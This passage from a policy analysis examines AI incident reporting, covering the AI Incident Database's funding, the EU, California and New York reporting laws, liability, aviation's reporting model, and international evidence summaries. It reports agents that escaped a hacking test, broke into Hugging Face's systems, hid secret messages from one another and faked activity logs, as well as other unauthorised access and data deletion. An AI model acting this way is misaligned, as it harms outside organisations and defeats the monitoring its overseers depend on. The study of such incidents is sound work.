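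Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly found behaviour in everyday use that researchers had previously reported only in experiments. Such cases are valuable because a model may act differently when it detects a test. They do not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone, and intent is often hard to judge from a short transcript.

Officials can find gaps in a proposed law by checking which past incidents it would have covered. A law that required companies to report only deaths and injuries would apparently have covered none of Atherton's seven cases. A law that included property damage might have covered the four in which an agent deleted files or data, but only if it treated data as property. Another case was a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service that tracks customers' spending, and lawyers could argue about whether that service was critical infrastructure. Officials cannot use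 the database to predict how many reports a law would produce, because it does not include every incident.

### Who pays for the work

The AIID is free to use, and more than 400,000 people used it in 2025. In November alone, according to McGregor, it transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database. In December, traffic exceeded the free capacity of its servers, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor wondered whether AI agents caused some of the traffic.

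In January 2026 he appealed for donations and institutional support, but he doubted that philanthropic grants were suited to routine maintenance. He preferred sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which help other businesses manage AI risks and follow the law. The Responsible AI Collaborative planned a one-year trial with a small group of these companies, led by Trustible. Sponsors would get early access to incident data and direct input into how the database develops.

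This arrangement is probably safer than taking money from the companies whose models appear in the records. But compliance firms benefit when their customers worry about incidents, and they may want the database to focus on the problems their products address. The appeal does not say how the editors would handle such requests. If the AIID published each sponsor's requests, readers could judge the sponsors' influence.

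The counts also depend on funding, because editors' time costs money. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes automated labelling, which could speed up part of the work. For now, much depends on a few people, as it does with newsletters. Atherton co-wrote the editors' guide, ran the Balkan searches and wrote the roundup that reported the results. If he had less time for such searches, the database might record fewer incidents even in a year when AI caused more harm.

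## What do governments learn from the incidents that companies report?

The company that built a model often knows details of an incident that public databases lack, such as which version failed and what its logs contain. Governments have started to demand some of this information. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require the largest developers to report their worst incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

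### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Threshold | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by the model | Nearly the same as California's |
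| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What is published | No individual reports | No individual reports; a yearly anonymised summary goes to the Legislature and Governor | A yearly public summary |
| Who else can see reports | National authorities, where appropriate | The Legislature, the Governor, federal and state agencies, if officials choose to share | Other government authorities, if DIGIT chooses to share |

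Companies sign the voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California asks for far less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report later but does not have to. New York asks for the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Such a report can alert an official to an incident, but the official would then have to ask the company what went wrong and why.

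California's law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

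A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost a company $100 million and hurt nobody would probably fall below this threshold.

New York originally planned to make companies report more than California does. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that California had weakened its rule on hacking so that companies would report only cases with physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm. New York then amended its law. An encyclopaedia article on the final version, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

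The main remaining difference is how quickly companies must report. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the state's official page, New York's 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. A company therefore cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. Both states also require companies to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

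### What the public will see

Nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies shared with lawmakers may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. Officials may share a report with other parts of the state or federal government, but the law doesn't require them to, and they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack).

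From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due that day. The office must send each report to the Legislature and the Governor. The law doesn't require the office to publish it, though the state's register has a column for a link to each report.

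The summary may not contain much. Few companies train models this large, and if the office reviews only two incidents in a year, it will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing whose they were. A year with no reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because companies might have had none that met the threshold or might have failed to report them. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

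*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because officials can learn about risks before deciding on stricter rules. The guide also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

New York promises a little more. Each year, DIGIT will publish a summary of the incidents it has received, its observations on the safety of the largest models and any changes it recommends to the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The encyclopaedia article gives 2028 as the year of the first report. In both states, the public can also report suspected incidents, so officials do not have to rely entirely on companies.

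Both states can also let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead. California would accept only a rule at least substantially equivalent to its own, but a federal rule could meet that standard without requiring companies to send California any reports. If Congress passed such a rule, the state could stop receiving incident reports directly from companies based there.

### The Hugging Face breach

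In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. SB 53 had little to do with what the public and governments learned about the incident, or who they learned it from.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | An intrusion with more than 17,000 automated actions |
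| Days later | OpenAI | The public | Its own models had carried out the attack |
| 10 August | A California emergency official | A State Assembly hearing | The breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | The public | Reports on how the attack happened |
| By 18 September | OpenAI | EU authorities | Notice of the breach |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's August technical report dates that discovery to 20 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also contacted law enforcement and other government authorities.

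The official at the hearing was Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that his office later said SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Three of the four definitions clearly do not apply, because the breach killed or injured no one and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

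The fourth, on deception, is less clear. The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and says it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception to defeat monitoring and that the exception doesn't cover it, but would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, although his office may have had information from OpenAI by then.

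A report to California might not have added much anyway. The 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 4 August, well after OpenAI's public announcement, and the form covers only four items. New York's deadline would have been 23 July, but its threshold is nearly the same, so it would probably not have received a report either.

The best public account of the agents' behaviour came from METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI set the limits of their work. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. A regulator would most want to know these things, and California's attorney general has opened an investigation that could look into them. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records,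 with little success.

The EU did receive a notification. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. That worry is reasonable because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, which leaves much to the voluntary code. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of the models in the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but a similar attack by an unreleased model alone could lead to a dispute about whether the Act applied.

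Other breaches fell outside SB 53 too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would bring breaches like the one at Hugging Face within the law's scope, but not cases where a model escapes a test without threatening anyone else's data. The monitoring would also be useful to officials only if developers had to report what they found.

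### The Medicare case in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until September. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effects on privacy minor. The available evidence suggested that the agent had not obtained citizens' personal data.

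A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. California's and New York's deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so neither would have affected the weeks between June and August when OpenAI did not know about the incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from a roundtable held before either case, lists late detection among the main problems with serious AI incidents. Shorter deadlines may weaken a company's incentive to look for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring.

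The Australian government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents to the authorities within fixed periods. These incidents could include misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. The government will also consider requiring companies to maintain safety controls throughout a model's life, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changes in standards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new AI safety regulator.

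Australia has only agreed to consider a law, and what it learns will depend on the law's details. The review also proposed considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable measures to stop a model from causing harm. This might make companies more careful, but it could also let prosecutors use an honest incident report as evidence.

### Liability and silence

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks legal risk already keeps companies quiet about incidents. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that anyone suing for damages has to show harm, and an incident record describes harm. Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, so a frank account of what failed and why would help them prove their case, even though it would also help engineers prevent the next failure.

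McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He thinks courts may come to treat AI systems as products that can be defective. Many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes, without calling them incidents.

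McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it would do little for anyone outside the company, and another developer could make the same mistake.

The penalties for not reporting are small relative to large developers' revenue. A large developer that breaks California's rule faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers are defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than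 0.2% of a year's revenue.

McGregor's argument is plausible, but he bases it on his experience and legal reasoning and does not measure how many reports liability prevents. The events of 2026 fit his argument only partly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breaches that SB 53 did not require them to report. But Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and journalists made the German case public.

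Investors seem to learn little about AI incidents either. Between November 2022 and September 2025, US public companies rarely mentioned safety in the reports they filed on particular AI-related events. Almost all of these reports concerned commercial ventures, such as licensing deals and cloud contracts. The companies may not have broken any rule, because they generally have to disclose only events that matter to a reasonable investor, and many AI incidents are probably too small to affect a large company's finances.

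*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require compensation or corrections for many customers. This would make filings more useful, but they would still omit near misses that cost shareholders nothing, and companies without publicly traded shares mostly do not file such reports.

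People disagree about whether reporting increases legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned that a broad national database could invite litigation and collect information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants such a database, replied that a company that takes part and acts on what it learns has evidence that it behaved reasonably. Her argument works best for companies that fix the problems they report, because a company that reported a flaw and then left it alone would have documented its own negligence.

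### Where governments could start

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of security incidents. Governments have collected and shared data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Collecting evidence of harm is much harder politically when it could increase the liability of powerful companies. Once a government has the staff and systems to handle security reports, it can extend them to other kinds of incident.

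A system that collected only security incidents would have captured the Hugging Face breach, which California's law did not. Such a system would miss a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, and a coding agent that deleted a company's files using permissions it had been given. McGregor wants governments to label the data clearly as AI security incidents, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

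He hopes that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, will support this approach. The bill would define terms such as vulnerability, hazard, misuse and safety incident, and set out steps towards federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary ones. McGregor expects hard bargaining over the definitions and thresholds. In May 2026, the federal standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incident management, where Turri's talk, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), covered how organisations record incidents.

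The research organisation GovAI wants governments to go further. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, points out that the public learned of the recent breaches from researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators. It recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Companies would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer. They would also have to plan how to fix failures, and officials would check that they had done so.

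GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary investigation of the July breach did not provide this, and neither do the EU's rules, which don't require an outside investigation or make developers share lessons with one another. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly proposed in 2024 that an independent agency investigate significant incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

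Broader reporting has drawbacks. If every failed escape from a test counted as a near miss, officials might receive thousands of reports, too many to read. Companies would also have more reason to fear lawsuits. To address this fear, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. GovAI and McGregor start from different positions, but both accept that companies will not write frank reports if doing so mainly helps their opponents in court.

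Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. Officials cannot rely on the agreement for information because it does not give them access.

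### What makes aviation reporting work

McGregor, GovAI's safe harbours and the supporters of a national database all rely on the idea that people report failures more readily when they do not expect punishment. Aviation is the usual example. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

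Blame-free reporting in aviation has limits. Under FAA rules, a person who unintentionally broke a rule can avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, if the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that investigates them independently. People can still sue the airline, but courts cannot admit the Board's own accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

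Several conditions support aviation's reporting system. NASA has no power to fine anyone, so people can report to it without handing evidence to the regulator. The system protects people who report honest mistakes, but not deliberate violations. Accidents go through a mandatory channel, so learning about a crash doesn't depend on voluntary reports. People also need to see that someone acts on what they report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice of recipient, the anonymity of reporters and the follow-up after a report as separate design decisions. A government that copied aviation's confidentiality without its independent investigators would get a much weaker system.

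Aviation's approach to incident reporting is harder to apply to AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so NASA can remove the name from a report and still publish a useful account. Only a few companies train the largest models, so the details that make an incident worth studying, such as the model's tools and the test's design, may also identify the developer. Governments also know how safe flying is per mile, as McGregor told Bloomberg Government, but have no such figure for AI agents.

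Aviation's confidential reports also come mostly from individuals, while the AI laws require companies to report. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules help someone who wants to accuse an employer of wrongdoing, but an engineer who had misconfigured a sandbox and watched an agent nearly escape would have no equivalent of NASA to report to.

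## How is the evidence summarised for policymakers?

Incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. To judge what AI models can do and how dangerous they may become, officials mostly rely on summaries that others write. Two of these have an international mandate: the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British project, and the reports of a scientific panel at the United Nations.

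### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing one until the participating countries choose a long-term international host.

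Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report but do not write the text. For the second edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The nations include China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine but not the United States, although it attended the Bletchley summit and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

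The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel of senior scientists then read the combined draft, as did reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on an assessment of their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

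The rules for choosing evidence are loose. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first edition, allows sources without peer review because the field moves quickly, but writers are supposed to use "only high-quality sources". They must also say where experts agree, where they disagree and why, and how the evidence is limited. The rules don't require a systematic review of the kind used in medicine, or set any other method for searching the literature, so readers can't easily tell which studies the writers considered and left out. The second edition marks many references to companies' own publications with an asterisk, which helps readers see where a claim depends on a developer's own account.

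Under the 2024 rules, the Chair, Bengio, has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. If the advisory panel can't agree on a point, he settles it, and members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The second edition describes much the same arrangement, in which the panel gave only technical feedback and the Chair has ultimate responsibility. No government can veto a sentence of the report, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, although people sometimes compare the two bodies' reports.

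The rules also forbid policy recommendations. They give no reason, but the ban probably lets countries with very different policies nominate advisers without appearing to endorse one another's laws. The report therefore describes measures such as incident reporting and layered safeguards and discusses how well they work, but leaves officials to choose among them.

### Key Updates and short formats

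By October 2025, nine months after the first edition, its Chair and the lead writers of the second had decided that a yearly report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives several examples of what had changed. The best models' score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. In one study, leading models' success rate at reproducing real software vulnerabilities in one attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30%. The team published a short Key Update on capabilities and risks in October, and a second on technical safeguards and risk management in November.

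During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. The second edition reports this, but policymakers could already read it in the October update.

| Event | Date | Days since the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5, the last of the cases the October article names | 7 August 2025 | 77 |
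| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 146 |
| Last day for evidence in the second edition | 30 November 2025 | 192 |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 257 |

All the named cases were public by the release of GPT-5. The Key Update appeared 69 days after that release, and the full report appeared after 180 days. At least 65 of the 180 days fell after the cut-off for evidence, so part of the delay came from review and production. This finding was also easy to report because the companies had announced it themselves. A finding that depends on a new experiment takes longer to reach policymakers, because researchers first have to run the experiment and write it up.

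The second edition has a one-page list of the main developments since the previous edition and a three-page executive summary. Each section has separate parts on what has changed, the difficulties for policymakers and gaps in the evidence. The edition also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

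An adviser with one afternoon to find out whether AI models help people make weapons could read the executive summary and the seven pages on biological and chemical risks. The summary says that developers could not rule out that their models could help novices make such weapons, and that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still stop people from obtaining them. These pages are a much better use of an afternoon than a 200-page system card, but they don't cover models released since November 2025. The adviser would still need the system card for Anthropic's later judgment on Mythos 5.1.

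### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when the panel thinks they are needed.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
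|---|---|---|
| Members | A Chair, the writers he appoints, and advisers nominated by 29 countries and three organisations | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed from over 2,600 applicants |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Final say | The Chair | The panel, without UN review or approval |
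| Recommendations | None | None |
| Published so far | Interim report, two full editions, two Key Updates | Preliminary report (1 July 2026), one thematic brief (21 September 2026) |
| Next step | No date announced in the second edition | Annual report for a UN meeting in May 2027 |

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. A review is planned for 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue.

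The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* 120 days later, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Like Bengio's report, it also warns that clear proof of a risk may arrive too late for governments to use.

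The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the UN panel fills a gap no existing body addresses, and contrasts it with "one-off reports". That description undersells Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which had published two full editions by the time the panel first met. The panel differs mainly in its breadth and in how it chooses its members. The International AI Safety Report also narrowed its scope in 2026, dropping bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. The UN report is the better starting point for officials who want to know how AI affects schools, while those interested in cyberattacks or loss of control will probably find more detail in Bengio's.

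Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. This should make it easier to divide the work between the two reports, but it also makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks. He has less power on the UN panel, as one of 40 members, than over the report he chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deals with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and it reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

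The brief helps officials understand the incident, but the panel has no power to make a company answer questions. It had to rely on what OpenAI had disclosed and what METR had been free to examine, and METR had agreed not to study whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR's report, the brief and a newspaper story about the brief are therefore three accounts of largely the same evidence.

### Who reads for officials inside government

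Officials turn to national bodies for day-to-day questions that international reports don't answer, such as whether to warn hospitals about a model due for release next month. Only some of these bodies can run tests.

| Body | What it can test itself | What it must get from others |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Released models, and unreleased ones that companies share | Early access, and details of training and internal use |
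| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same | The same |
| EU scientific panel | Nothing alone; members may help the European AI Office evaluate a model | Access and documents, which EU officials can demand by law |
| Parliamentary research services | Nothing | All test results |
| New York's research centre | Models that are already available | Anything about unreleased models |

The UK institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But it has no legal right to see a model before release. In September 2026, the press reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI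 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The administration changed its mind in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's advice to British officials therefore depends in part on American policy.

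The US centre, which was set up within the standards agency NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements for early access. Neither institute needs permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The US centre tested such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

The EU has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, its scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, and can ask the European Commission to demand information from the developer. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. These powers help only if the panel notices the problem, which again requires it to read what others have found.

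Parliamentary research services summarise evidence for legislators but do no testing themselves. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members of the US Congress and publishes general reports. In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology publishes short briefings that outside experts review, and the European Parliament has its own research service. Researchers at these services know what legislators need and can answer specific questions, which an international report cannot do. But the services cover every subject a parliament debates, so they probably have few people who can judge an evaluation harness or a confidence interval.

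New York launched its own centre at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. They will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. One of the centre's co-chairs, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, also wants to work on mathematical methods for keeping agents inside their sandboxes.

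Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies the centre's main weakness, which is that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, but it won't give the centre access to unreleased models. The centre can check a company's claims about a product people already use, but it could not have warned anyone about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI.

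### Do officials use the summaries?

Members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel are supposed to share and promote its findings in their own countries. For example, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, summarises the second edition, names the Australian adviser and links to the text. The department also says that the uncertainty about AI's future highlights the need for developers and policymakers to adopt "appropriate risk management practices". The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the department notes, so officials had begun to make their own. The page shows that the department knows about the report, but not that the report changed a decision.

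California offers better evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he said he would work with a group of leading researchers on a more evidence-based approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report and recommends more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, includes all three, and its opening section refers to the group's work. The international summary therefore reached the law through a local one, which, unlike the international one, could make recommendations.

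When legislators cite a report, that doesn't prove the evidence changed anyone's mind, because they may be citing it to support a bill they already wanted. A better test would be to compare drafts from before and after a summary came out, or to ask the staff who wrote the drafts what they had read.

The UN panel has a guaranteed audience because it presents its report each year at a meeting open to all governments. On the day the Hugging Face brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the two together. However, Finland and Norway had led work on the declaration, and the shared date does not show that the brief influenced it.

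### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Officials facing the evidence dilemma can make two mistakes, waiting too long or acting too early. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm. The report does not say which mistake is worse, and people who agree about most of the science disagree about that.

Adam Thierer, who doubted the value of a national incident database, has made one of the fullest cases for waiting to regulate. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology unless someone can make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. He says that societies learn by trial and error, so rules based on worst cases stop them from finding out what would have gone well. He also argues that most problems can be dealt with when they appear, often under existing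 law.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, in which case the law could give people a false sense of security.

Later evidence gives that objection some support. In an October 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues say that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use the amount of computing in training to decide which models to cover, so they could miss models that deserve attention if progress continues to come from other sources.

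In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential but object to requiring too much of it before regulating. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and companies control much of the information about their own models. They argue that a high standard of evidence therefore leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study, even serious ones. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

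That history shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes one is stalling. Evidence on tobacco was also strong by the mid-1960s, while evidence on some of the worst AI risks still comes mostly from laboratory studies and theory. The argument about who controls the information is stronger, because waiting may not produce much more evidence if companies hold it and have no duty to share it.

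Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that regulation should begin by helping people find and study the risks. They list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and find that seven governments, including the EU, China and the United States, could all do more. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, that policy should respond to evidence and also help generate it. Governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

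Bommasani and Casper helped write the second International AI Safety Report, which may be one reason it lists gaps in the evidence so carefully. Their proposals also address part of the argument for waiting, because a duty to report incidents burdens a company far less than a ban on releasing a model and produces some of the evidence that Newsom wanted. But the duty has to be broad enough to be useful, and California's did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

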